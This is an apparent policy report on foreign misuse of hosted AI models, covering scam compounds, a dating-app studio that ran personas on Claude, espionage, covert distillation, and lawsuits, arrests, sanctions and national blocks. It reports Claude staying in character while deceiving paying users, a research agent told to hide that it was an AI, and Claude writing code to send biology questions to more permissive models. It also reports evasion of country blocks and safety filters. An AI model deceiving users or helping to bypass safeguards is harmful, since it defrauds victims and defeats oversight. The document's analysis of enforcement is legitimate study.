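AI companies could run that kind of test themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can see what people ask of their hosted models, and they know the date of every ban. But they mostly publish case studies, which describe in detail how a few groups used a model and seldom cover what those groups did after the ban.

### Scam groups in Cambodia and Myanmar

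OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that very likely worked from Cambodia, probably in or around the border town of Poipet. Its members used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to victims, invent dating profiles and investment experts, and make pictures of forged passports, legal notices and trading screens. They ran romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time.

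Some of them also used ChatGPT to keep records of workers' debts, fines and pay deductions, and to make adverts for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, meals and work permits. Other conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. OpenAI cannot tell from this which workers were there by force, but the records, which apparently come from managers, match what survivors have told researchers.

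WhatsApp gave OpenAI the lead that started the investigation. OpenAI banned the accounts, passed information to other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the group to come back. It did not report whether the steps worked.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers two more operations that very likely ran from Cambodia. In one, which OpenAI calls Date Bait, scammers bought adverts for a fake escort agency and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram. There, automated software and workers using ChatGPT kept the conversation going until a "mentor" took over and pressed the victim to pay for one "mission" after another. The group's daily reports listed a "kill" value for each victim, the amount it hoped to take at the end. At least one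 user listed their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

In the other operation, False Witness, scammers posed as lawyers who could, for an upfront fee, recover money that people had lost to fraud. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate, but also to make a fake bar association card. The FBI has publicly warned about the same scam, which gives OpenAI's account some outside support.

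The damage estimates are weaker because they rest on what the scammers typed. OpenAI says in one place that the Date Bait scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, and in another that it may have been talking to hundreds at a time, which is a different claim. It also converts a demand for 20.5 million rupiah into $12,000, about ten times the actual value.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a scam centre, very probably in Myanmar, whose staff used ChatGPT to draw up schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage accounts. Some also asked it what punishment scammers face. Another group, probably in Cambodia, sent mass texts to American phones, including one to an OpenAI investigator. People who responded joined a WhatsApp group where half a dozen accounts chatted about their investments. The scammers had written the whole conversation in Chinese and translated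 it in one block. When WhatsApp closed the groups, they generated messages blaming the closures on a competitor's false complaint.

Most of these groups added AI to scams they were already running. A group that loses its ChatGPT accounts still has its workers, scripts and victims' phone numbers, so a ban probably makes its messages somewhat less fluent and inconveniences it for a few days.

### A dating business that ran on Claude

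A ban should hurt a business more if it uses a model in place of workers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes such a business, an app studio in China with more than 20 dating apps aimed at Americans. The apps promised real people, but about three in four profiles were personas played by Claude, Anthropic's model. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people in about 2.36 million messages. Users paid for messages and matches with in-app coins.

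If Claude wrote all those messages, it wrote about 169,000 a day. A person sending one every 30 seconds for twelve hours a day would send 1,440, so the studio would have needed nearly 120 people to do the same work. The studio still hired gig workers for what Claude could not do, such as live video calls, and a small model from another company suggested replies for them to tap.

Anthropic's safeguards did little to stop the studio, because its instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app and no single conversation revealed the payments or the deception. In a few cases Claude noted the harm in its reasoning, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character.

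Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with Apple, Google and the AI companies whose models were used for the other jobs. It did not report whether the apps were switched to another model. The studio had bought its access through Chinese resellers, who hold many accounts and replace any they lose, so it had a ready source of new accounts.

Some sellers offer the same service to other scammers. Anthropic (2025) reported in August on a Telegram bot that wrote dating-app messages for romance scammers.

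### What the case reports leave out

Anthropic warns that the cases it reports are the most notable and novel ones it found, not typical misuse. Readers therefore cannot use them to estimate how common any kind of misuse is or whether it is growing.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024, or about two a month. In October 2025, OpenAI said that people used ChatGPT to identify scams "millions of times a month", up to three times as often as scammers used it to commit them. If "millions" means at least two million, scammers were using ChatGPT at least 670,000 times a month. OpenAI does not define a "use", one busy scam centre could account for thousands, and the company probably bans many accounts without writing about them. Even so, two published networks a month can cover only a small part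 of that activity.

The larger totals that companies publish measure how much enforcement they do, not how much it reduces fraud. Microsoft's *Cyber Signals Issue 9* (2025) reports that between April 2024 and April 2025 the company stopped $4 billion in fraud attempts and blocked about 1.6 million automated sign-ups an hour. That is about 14 billion sign-ups a year, more than the world's population, so most must be repeat attempts by the same software. The figures also cover all kinds of fraud, whether or not it involved AI.

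One of OpenAI's cases gives some evidence of open-weight model use, which companies normally cannot see. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model and that the wider programme ran Chinese models locally.

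Data from outside the AI companies would help, but police and victims seldom record whether a scammer used AI. Lucente gives this as one reason why striking individual cases shape policy. Lucente's review also cites an Interpol assessment that AI-enhanced fraud is substantially more profitable than traditional fraud, but nobody can check this without comparable figures for scams with and without AI.

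### What insiders say about AI

Interviews with industry insiders avoid some of these problems. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 were higher up, including team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The paper also includes interviews with five victims.

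From late 2024 the interviewers asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they spoke to after that reported using ChatGPT every day. Workers polished their drafts with it, translated messages, or pasted in a victim's chat history and asked for a reply. Fewer than 35 per cent described anything closer to automation, such as model-written opening messages or one worker handling several victims at once.

Amerhauser and Thill saw little of this in their fieldwork a few months earlier. Compounds may have adopted ChatGPT in those few months. But Gressel and colleagues recruited their 34 participants through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, so the sample is not random.

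Nobody described a compound that had automated the middle stage of a romance scam, when the scammer spends weeks building trust. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model's output.

The potential labour saving is large. In one Myanmar division of about 300 people, 87 per cent of staff made first contact with victims or built trust, according to insiders' floor plans and staffing data. The other 13 per cent were managers, money launderers, technical staff or people who took over at the end to extract the money. The paper applies the 87 per cent figure to scam labour in general, although it comes from a single division.

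### Testing a model against human operators

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a model could build trust. They recruited volunteers from a university community and told them they would spend a week getting to know two people on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person with six hours' training, and the other was a software agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to converse and GPT-4o to summarise earlier chats. Both followed a seven-day plan that the researchers had drawn from scam manuals and victims' chats.

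The agent split long messages into bursts, added small typos, waited before answering and went offline at night. The researchers told it not to reveal that it was an AI, and this instruction alone overrode the models' training to disclose that. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to the model and trusted it more overall than the human partner (p = 0.007). The model scored clearly higher on emotional trust and sense of connection, but not on reliability or a separate scale for online trust. When asked to install the app, 46 per cent did so for the model and 18 per cent for the human partner.

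Those percentages mean that about ten of the 22 people obeyed the model and about four obeyed the human. In an exact test for paired answers, the difference would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if all four who obeyed the human had also obeyed the model. The trust result is therefore firmer than the compliance result.

The human partners were also a weak benchmark. They were university staff who chatted as part of their normal duties, without a scammer's months of practice or fear of punishment. The two partners recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some people may simply have preferred one of the apps. Nobody had to hand over money. On the other hand, both models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are probably better at this.

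The researchers also ran romance-scam conversations through moderation tools from Meta, Google and OpenAI. The three tools flagged none of the conversations. Friendly, attentive messages look harmless until somebody asks for money, which is also why the dating studio's instructions to Claude raised no alarm.

### Scam groups that need fewer workers

Compounds exist because the industry needs many workers and has to keep them from leaving. If a model took over the work of the 87 per cent, a division of 300 would need about 40 people, who could fit in a large rented house. Syndicates would have less reason to traffic workers, but police and monitors would lose the big buildings that satellites can see and the escaped workers who can testify.

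Gressel and colleagues expect raids to speed up the replacement of workers with AI, because every crackdown makes captive workers more expensive and more dangerous to hold, while the price of using a model keeps falling. They also expect people to keep handling the last stage, extracting the money, because insiders said that syndicates trust only their best staff with it. The dating studio partly supports this argument, since it replaced most of its chat staff without a compound. But it sold in-app coins, which takes much less persuasion than talking someone out of their savings.

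Account bans would then disrupt scams more. A compound whose workers lose ChatGPT can return to translation software, but a group that relies on a model to converse with victims has to stop until it finds another model.

### Intrusion and mass extraction

People abroad misuse hosted models for spying as well as for scams. Anthropic reports that a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to spy on governments, mostly Ukraine's, and on drone makers. It says the activity is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian foreign intelligence. AI agents sent phishing emails, sorted stolen data and checked whether antivirus programs could detect the operator's tools. The agents rewrote any detected tool until the program missed it. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations. Microsoft had separately described one of the techniques,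 an attack on hotel wifi guests, in July 2026.

As of October 2025, OpenAI had found no sign that its models gave hackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a shift from early experiments to industrial-scale use. Models improved greatly in between, so the change is probably real, but each company chose which cases to report.

Rival AI developers also misuse hosted models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation is a normal technique when the stronger model's owner agrees. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of covertly distilling Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and gives totals for five of them.

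| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some customers' requests to Claude without telling them. Anthropic believes one of these customers was probably linked to the Chinese army and was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. A user can get past a country restriction this way without knowing it.

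Anthropic competes with all of these companies, and outsiders cannot check how it identified them. Other companies' complaints lend some support to its claims. Google (2026) reports frequent extraction attempts against its models and says it disabled the accounts, though it attributes the attempts to private companies "all over the world", not only in China.

### Country rules and what they stop

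OpenAI blocks access from North Korea. Anthropic does not serve China, Russia or Iran, among other countries, and since September 2025 it has also refused companies majority-owned by firms based in places it does not serve. When its systems flag an account for possibly breaking these rules, Anthropic can demand proof of identity and close the account if the user provides none.

An ownership rule works only if the company can identify the owner. Shell companies make this hard for OFAC too. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer MiniMax used a shell company with no visible link to itself to resell access to American models, and probably to collect the conversations for training.

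Users can also easily disguise their location. Thirty of the 34 scam insiders said they had instructions to reach ChatGPT through a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reports that Russian users also reached ChatGPT through VPNs, in their case to promote a dubious think tank.

Most people who get around the rules may be doing ordinary work. Anthropic checked 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It also found that a Russian team building attack drones had nine accounts and had used eight of those accounts only for normal freelance jobs.

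All this evidence comes from people who got past country blocks. Threat reports don't include people who gave up at the sign-up page, so the reports make the blocks look less effective than they are. A company could estimate how many people gave up by comparing sign-up attempts from a country before and after blocking access there.

Country restrictions also give companies a simple reason to close an account. One researcher used Claude to study animal venoms, with the stated aim of finding painkillers, though the same work could have produced toxins. Anthropic's biology filter was designed to keep novices from making known biological weapons, so it let most of this research on new compounds through. Anthropic closed the account for evading the country restriction, without having to prove harmful intent.

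OpenAI says that scam centres very often try to restart after a ban, but it does not say how often they succeed. AI companies say more about other kinds of users.

| User | What the company did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Platform giving virus researchers covert access to Claude | Anthropic banned the accounts and helped close the relay networks | Operator back within days |
| Alibaba | Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts | Traffic moved quickly to a second pool |
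| Zhipu | Anthropic strengthened cyber safeguards on its Fable model | Staff switched to an older Claude model and a rival company's |
| Influence operation that OpenAI calls A2Z | OpenAI banned it in 2024 | Anthropic caught the same actor using Claude in 2025 |

The platform's operator also rewrote its software to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code after the operator described the job as a way to avoid unnecessary refusals.

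Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that workers had strict instructions to avoid Chinese models because their bosses feared the Chinese government would be watching. A compound banned by an American company may therefore find it harder to switch models than a laboratory in China would, at least until the compound runs a model on its own computers.

Zhipu's staff chose the older Claude model because they thought its safeguards were weaker. Anthropic also reports that a bird flu researcher outside the United States did the work on its weakest class of models, where the strictest biology filters did not apply. In both cases the filters on the strongest models had more effect than the country rule, which both users evaded without much trouble. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its filters work, but it also published the cases where they failed.

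## Lawsuits, arrests, sanctions and national blocks over AI misuse

An AI company can close an account, but only courts, police and governments can fine the person behind it, take over their website or search their house. Since late 2024, they have begun to use measures familiar from enforcement against scam compounds on people who misuse AI models from abroad. Only about half a dozen cases are public in enough detail to compare.

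### Microsoft and the stolen accounts

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people, whose group it calls Storm-2139, in a federal court in Virginia. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members used login credentials that customers had left exposed online to get into hosted AI services. The report says they then resold the access with instructions for making images that the services forbid, including sexual images of celebrities.

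The trade depended on API keys, long passwords that let a program use a company's service and that also identify the account to bill. Buyers sent requests to a server the group controlled, which attached a stolen key and forwarded each request to Microsoft's version of OpenAI's image model. Microsoft says the defendants made thousands of harmful images this way.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) relies on US federal laws against hacking, breaking digital locks, trademark abuse and racketeering, plus two claims under Virginia law. None of these laws is about AI or sexual images, and the celebrities are not parties to the case. Microsoft could sue because somebody had broken into its computers, which would not have happened if the group had made the same pictures with an open-weight model on its own machines.

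The people who allegedly ran the service lived in at least five countries besides the United States, so Microsoft had to explain why a court in Virginia should hear the case. It pointed to the group's suppliers in the state. The group had one web address ending in .org and another in .net, and the companies that run those endings are both in Reston. The group also copied its images to an Amazon server in Virginia. As a fallback, Microsoft cited a federal rule covering foreigners who have substantial dealings with the United States as a whole but not with any single state. The supplier argument would apply to a large share of the world's websites, whoever runs them.

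The judge let Microsoft seize a website that was central to the operation, and the filings became public in January 2025. Members of the group started blaming one another in their chat channels. Some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse other members, and one wrote that a rival's server had more than 3,500 users. Others posted the lawyers' personal details.

In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified one person in Illinois and another in Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois for the same reason, and said it was preparing to refer the group to police in the United States and abroad.

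Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases that runs to June 2026, credits the seizure with cutting off the group's income. The entry mentions no arrests, though entries for other cases do. After Microsoft seized 338 web addresses from RaccoonO365, a service that sold phishing kits and had added an AI-powered product, police in Nigeria made arrests within three months. Members of another phishing group received prison terms of two to three years in Egypt.

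Microsoft does not say whether Storm-2139's members started again. They could have done so easily, because, according to the complaint, they kept their software in public code repositories. A new operator would need only a copy of the software, a web address and newly stolen keys.

Microsoft publishes one outcome figure for a different case, against a group in Vietnam called Storm-1152 that used automation and AI to open about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale. Seizing the group's infrastructure cut fraudulent sign-ups by about 60 per cent. The figure has no period or baseline, so nobody can tell whether the drop lasted longer than the one that followed the booter seizures of 2022, which lasted about six weeks.

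### Arrests in Operation Cumberland

On 26 February 2025, police in several countries simultaneously arrested suspected members of a group that distributed fully AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse* reports at least 25 arrests. Danish police led the operation, called Cumberland, and Europol coordinated it.

Europol has no power to arrest anyone, so it passes information to national police, who act under their own law. The Council of Europe's *Denmark, Bosnia and Herzegovina and others* describes how this worked in Bosnia and Herzegovina, which is not an EU member. The cybercrime unit in Banja Luka used information from Europol to identify and arrest one man. Arresting suspects where they live avoids extradition, which was so important in the cases of Chen Zhi and She Zhijiang. It also lets governments try their own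 citizens.

Even so, Europol said the lack of national legislation made investigators' work "exceptionally challenging". Many statutes on child abuse images assume a real child. Where a wholly artificial image is legal, police have no crime to investigate and no basis for helping a country that has banned it. Riehle (2025) adds in *Hit against AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that as artificial images multiply, police find it harder to identify the pictures that show a real child who needs rescue.

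Candid.Technology's *Europol and 19 countries crack down on AI-generated CSAMs* lists the countries that took part. Seventeen are in Europe, and the others are Australia and New Zealand. Anyone in the group who lived in a country not on the list, such as Russia, was unlikely to be arrested through Cumberland. The 25 arrests also don't measure how many AI-generated abuse images people made or shared in the following months.

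### Lawsuits against "nudify" services

In southern Spain, a juvenile court sentenced 15 schoolchildren to a year of probation in 2024 for AI-generated nude images of girls they knew. Fortune (2024) reports that the tool they used stayed online. Users are fairly easy to prosecute when they live near their victims, but the people who sell the tools are usually somewhere else.

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 popular nudify sites, based in Estonia, Serbia, Britain and elsewhere, under state and federal laws against deepfake pornography, revenge pornography and child pornography. His office had looked into the sites after two of its lawyers read an article about teenage victims.

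The first settlement came in June 2025, when Briver, one of the companies, accepted a permanent ban on running such sites and a $100,000 penalty, according to MLex's *Websites that make deepfake porn shut down, San Francisco city attorney announces* (2025). By then ten sites were offline or blocked in California. Eight months later, when Mantzarlis interviewed Chiu for *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (2026), 11 sites were closed, "at least in California".

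That qualification matters because a site that blocks Californian visitors can still serve everyone else. It is also unclear whether the share that closed is 11 of 16 or 11 of 22, because the lawsuit had grown to cover 22 services and Chiu described the 11 as among the sites "initially" sued.

Chiu's account of the defendants shows how far a city's lawyers could reach.

| Position in February 2026 | Defendants |
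|---|---|
| Settled | Briver and one individual |
| Served with court papers, default judgment expected | Itai Tech, Defirex, CodeBionic Labs |
| Served, no settlement or default announced | Three |
| Not yet served | One individual |

This covers nine of the ten companies and people named in the San Francisco City Attorney's second amended complaint, which also lists five defendants under placeholder names. A court gives a default judgment when a defendant ignores the case. The full names of Defirex and CodeBionic end in "OÜ", the Estonian term for a limited company. Estonia is an EU member with working courts, but San Francisco would still have to ask an Estonian court to recognise its judgment, and courts often decline to collect another country's civil penalties.

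The software is even harder to remove than the companies. According to the city's complaint, as quoted by KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, the sites use open-source models. Developers can add safeguards to new releases, but older releases and versions retrained on pornography continue to circulate, even after a defendant closes a site under a court order.

In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the company behind a group of nudify apps called CrushAI, in Hong Kong, where the company is registered. According to a news report reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta accuses the company of using several names to run more than 87,000 adverts that broke Meta's rules. A Hong Kong court can enforce its own orders against a local company, so Meta avoided the problem that San Francisco has in Estonia.

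But Meta asked for much less. Its suit aims to stop Joy Timeline from advertising CrushAI on Meta's own platforms, according to Indicator, which investigates digital deception and had reported on the adverts. Even if Meta wins everything it asked for, CrushAI can still advertise elsewhere and keep undressing people in photographs. Meta also had its own reputation to protect, since critics had accused it of doing too little about adverts it was paid to show.

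### Sanctions on AI-made disinformation

On 31 December 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned an Iranian organisation, a Russian organisation and the Russian organisation's director for trying to interfere in that year's presidential election. The Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere* mentions AI only in connection with the Russian organisation, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in Moscow, although press reports often describe the sanctions on both organisations as sanctions over AI.

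The Treasury says the centre worked with Russian military intelligence, the GRU, and used generative AI to write false stories quickly. The centre spread them across at least 100 websites that looked like local news outlets, so that the stories seemed to confirm one another. It also doctored a video to smear a vice-presidential candidate. Russian officials have denied the allegations, and GZERO Media's *Questions remain after sanctions on a Russian disinformation network* asked whether the campaign had a measurable effect on the election.

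The legal basis was an executive order on foreign election interference, along with older sanctions against the GRU and Russia. The government did not need a law about AI, because it would have had the same powers if people had written every story by hand.

Before the listing, the centre was already running its AI tools on its own server because it expected foreign web hosts to block it. The GRU paid for the server and contributed to the rent of the flat that housed it. The listing made it illegal for American companies to host the centre's websites or sell it access to a model, but the centre's own server needed neither service. The centre's helpers in the United States, who also received GRU money, were the part of the operation most exposed to sanctions.

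Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, studied a related network of fake news sites called CopyCop. It found that the network had changed little by September 2025 and was probably writing its articles with two uncensored versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. SC Media reports at least 200 new CopyCop sites since March 2025, which shows that the network could still register web addresses and fill them with articles. The count does not prove that its audience grew, because some of the new sites may have replaced ones that had gone offline.

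Sanctions cannot be the reason CopyCop avoids Western AI companies, because the Treasury was already describing the Moscow server when it imposed them. The American sanctions also did not cover John Mark Dougan, the man accused of running CopyCop. Dougan is a former Florida deputy sheriff who moved to Russia in 2016 and holds American and Russian citizenship. The EU sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in 2025 and added Dougan that December, The Moscow Times (2025) reports. The Council of the EU accuses him of spreading invented stories and AI-generated deepfakes, and cites reports that link him to the GRU and the centre. The EU sanctions can stop him from travelling in Europe and cut him off from any assets or suppliers he has in the EU, but they cannot take away his computers because he lives in Moscow.

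### Blocks on Grok and the EU ban

The best-known national blocks targeted an AI company rather than offenders. Around the turn of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images and post them on the social network X. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January 2026. All three restored access within weeks, after the company gave assurances or changed its safeguards.

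Regulators elsewhere left the service running and opened inquiries. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, investigated X under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission investigated it under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Both laws allow fines based on a company's worldwide turnover.

Any government can block a service with the cooperation of local internet companies, without asking the country where the service is based. Users can get around a block with a VPN. Blocks also cut off people who use the service lawfully, which gives governments a reason to lift them soon. Restoring access to Grok was part of the bargain with xAI, an identifiable company with a known address and customers it wanted to keep in the countries that blocked it. The operator of an anonymous nudify site has no reason to negotiate over access to one country when it can return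 there the next day under another web address.

None of this penalized the people who had typed the requests, though blocking Grok took a tool away from them. Local police could pursue users who lived in the same countries as their victims in a way that they could not pursue xAI.

The EU has since amended its AI Act to ban the tools themselves, including nudification apps and AI systems for producing child sexual abuse material. The European Commission announced that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Regulators can now act against a nudify service without evidence of a stolen key, a broken advertising rule or an identified victim. They still have to find the operator, and collecting a fine from a company in Hong Kong will be no easier for them than for San Francisco. The ban is too new to have produced results.

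### Where the defendants were

| Location of the targets | Cases | What enforcers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that cooperated with the investigation | Cumberland | 25 arrests |
| Friendly countries, civil suit only | San Francisco's Estonian defendants, Storm-2139's British defendant | Court papers served or names published |
| Hong Kong and Vietnam | Joy Timeline, two of Storm-2139's defendants | A suit in the local court, or names published |
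| Russia and Iran | Center for Geopolitical Expertise, Dougan, one of Storm-2139's defendants | Sanctions or names published, with the CopyCop network still active |
| Unknown | San Francisco's unnamed defendants, most of Storm-2139's users | Seized or closed websites at most |
| A company that wanted to stay in the market | Grok | Changes to the service within weeks |

Suspects went to jail only where police ran the case and the suspects' own governments took part. Microsoft sued a defendant in Britain and San Francisco sued companies in Estonia, both friendly countries where police could have acted, but a private company and a city cannot arrest people there. Naming and sanctioning people in Russia did not visibly slow them down.

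The comparison is weak because it rests on six episodes, all 25 arrests come from one of them, and the crimes differ as well as the countries. Police almost everywhere treat child abuse images as urgent, but a network of fake news sites breaks no criminal law in many democracies. If Dougan had lived in Denmark, Danish police might have had no reason to arrest him. Storm-2139 is the closest to a fair test, because its members did similar things from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong, Vietnam, Austria and the United States. If any criminal cases follow Microsoft's referrals, they should show which of those governments act on the same evidence.

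Quiet successes and ignored requests are missing from the record, as they are for diplomatic pressure on the scam compounds. When a platform cuts off a nudify service's payments, for example, there is no court file.

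## Which measures carry over to AI misuse, and where weak jurisdictions defeat them

Every measure against scam compounds relied on something the enforcers did not fully control, such as a government willing to make an arrest or a company able to close an account. A measure carries over to cross-border AI misuse only where what it relied on is still present.

### What each measure needs

Sanctions work only if the target has property or suppliers within reach. Prince Group had plenty of property abroad, whereas Saw Chit Thu's scam income came from land he controlled. People who misuse AI seldom own much abroad, but they buy from companies that care about the American market. The US Treasury can also sanction a company for giving a sanctioned group "technological support", the ground it used against the developers of Xinbi's two apps. It could do the same to a reseller that sold model access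 to a sanctioned scam group, without proving that the reseller had defrauded anyone.

A Section 311 measure works only against a financial institution that wants access to dollars. It could reach a firm that processes a reseller's payments, but not a user with a stolen card.

Extradition requires a named person and a host country willing to surrender him. Names are harder to get in AI cases. A provider can read an account's requests, but may have only a disposable email address, a stolen card and the location of a VPN server to identify the user. In compound cases, monitors could often find the owner in company records but could not show which frauds he had ordered.

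A takedown needs a supplier that can see the misuse and cut off the user. It also helps if the supplier can recognise users who return, but in most of the takedowns in the record, suppliers failed to do so.

A utility cut-off works only if the enforcers control something the offender cannot buy elsewhere. Thailand controlled the power lines into Myawaddy, but the compounds bought generators. The equivalent supply for AI is computing power, which people can rent from any country with an internet connection.

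Bilateral pressure works only when the host government controls the territory and has something to lose. The government must also be able to comply without ruining its own leaders, which is why Cambodia sent Chen Zhi to China and left most of the local owners alone.

### Four kinds of weak jurisdiction

Governments often describe a weak jurisdiction as one that "cannot or will not" act. That phrase covers at least four situations, and different measures fail in each.

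| Situation | Example | Measures that fail | Measures that can still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state does not control the ground | Myawaddy | Extradition, mutual legal assistance, pressure on the capital | Takedowns, pressure on whoever holds the ground |
| Officials profit | Protected compounds in Cambodia | Extradition of local owners, raids that depend on secrecy | Freezing property abroad, surrender of foreign-born bosses |
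| A rival state refuses | Russia, for Western victims | Extradition, mutual legal assistance, bilateral pressure | Takedowns, sanctions on foreign suppliers, arrest when a suspect travels |
| Police lack the means | Manila's cybercrime investigators | Complex prosecutions, quick requests for data | Extradition, joint police teams, evidence that foreign police collect |

Where the state has lost control of an area, the ministry that receives a request for evidence cannot send an officer to the address. If the armed group that replaced the state is willing to help, foreign police can sometimes get the evidence from it, as they did when the KNU handed Shunda Park's computers to Thailand.

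Where officials profit from the crime, they can learn from a formal arrest request whom the foreign police are investigating. It therefore makes sense to freeze the money and close the accounts before asking for an arrest.

A rival state may have capable police and still refuse to help other governments. Chinese courts sentenced members of the Kokang families to death for crimes that included defrauding Chinese citizens, so inability does not explain why China refuses other governments. The state may also be the offender's customer. Russian military intelligence paid for the server that produced fake American news stories, and Russian prosecutors are unlikely to help with that case.

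Lack of means is the most ordinary of the four. The Stimson Center's *The Accountability Gap* finds that local police often lack the staff, tools and training for digital cases, and that they put scams behind other crimes because each report looks small on its own. Evidence also disappears during delays. If an email company deletes its logs after 90 days and a request for mutual legal assistance takes six months, the company no longer has the logs to send.

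The situations are easy to confuse, and they need different remedies. Training and equipment help police who lack means, but training a force whose commanders take bribes may only make it better at protecting criminals. One way to tell the two apart is to offer to do the technical work. An overstretched force should accept and make the arrest, while one that protects the suspect will find another reason to wait. A single country can also fit several rows. In Cambodia, police near Bokor mountain said they were overwhelmed, while survivors described escort vehicles with military plates.

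### One fraud group, three ways of using AI

Suppose forty people run investment scams from a large house in a border zone held by a militia. An AI model writes most of the messages to victims in Germany and the United States, and a few experienced staff take over to ask for money. The country across the border cooperates with the victims' governments.

At first the group uses a hosted model from an American company, through a VPN and accounts from a reseller. The provider can read the requests, but it may need a tip from another company to recognise the fraud, because friendly messages look harmless. When the provider closes the accounts, the group has to stop until it gets new ones. The share of time the group loses is the number of days it takes to return divided by the number of days from one return to the next.

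| Days until the provider finds the group | Days until the group returns | Share of time without the model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 6% |
| 30 | 10 | 25% |
| 5 | 2 | 29% |

The numbers in the table are invented, and AI companies don't publish how long a group operates before it is found or how long it takes to return. But the table shows why a ban can be useful even if everybody evades it, and why a provider can gain as much by slowing a group's return as by finding it sooner.

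The group then downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented cloud computers, where the model's developer can no longer see its activity. The cloud company sees a customer name, a payment method and the amount of computing, but normally not the conversations, so it will probably act only if somebody else traces the server. Investigators sometimes do this, as the seizure of Huione's cloud account showed. If the group has kept a copy of its files, it can rebuild with another cloud company within hours or days.

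The group would not stand out as a big customer either. The dating studio that ran on Claude handled 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or about two a second. A single server with a few graphics processors can probably generate short replies at that rate, and forty fraudsters would need less capacity.

Finally the group buys its own machines and puts them in the house. A computer with four powerful graphics cards draws roughly two kilowatts, which a small generator can supply. Nobody outside can see what the model writes or switch it off.

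| Measure | Hosted model | Open-weight model on rented computers | Open-weight model on the group's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account closure by the AI company | Stops the model until the group gets a new account | No account to close | No account to close |
| Shutdown by a cloud company | Group rents no computers | Stops the model for hours or days, if someone traces the server | Group rents no computers |
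| Closure of messaging accounts and fake trading sites | Short interruption | Short interruption | Short interruption |
| Sanctions designation | AI companies must refuse listed members, if they recognise them | Cloud companies must do the same | Reaches only launderers, other suppliers and property abroad |
| Section 311 measure, stablecoin freeze | Makes laundering harder | Makes laundering harder | Makes laundering harder |
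| Extradition | Fails unless a named suspect leaves the zone | Fails unless a named suspect leaves the zone | Fails unless a named suspect leaves the zone |
| Power and internet cut-off by the neighbour | Fails once the group has a generator and a satellite dish | Same | Same, though the generator must also run the model |
| Bilateral pressure | Works only on the militia, and only if it has something to lose | Same | Same |
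| Bank holds and warnings in the victims' countries | Stop some payments | Stop some payments | Stop some payments |

Most of the table stays the same from left to right. The AI company drops out at the second stage and the cloud company at the third, but the group still has to reach victims, take their money and launder it, so messaging companies, banks and Tether keep whatever power they had.

Fraud is therefore an easy case. Someone who makes abuse images on his own computer for his own use doesn't need a victim to reply or a payment to arrive, so almost every measure that still works against the fraud group is useless against him. Hackers fall somewhere in between, because they still have to enter a network that someone else can defend.

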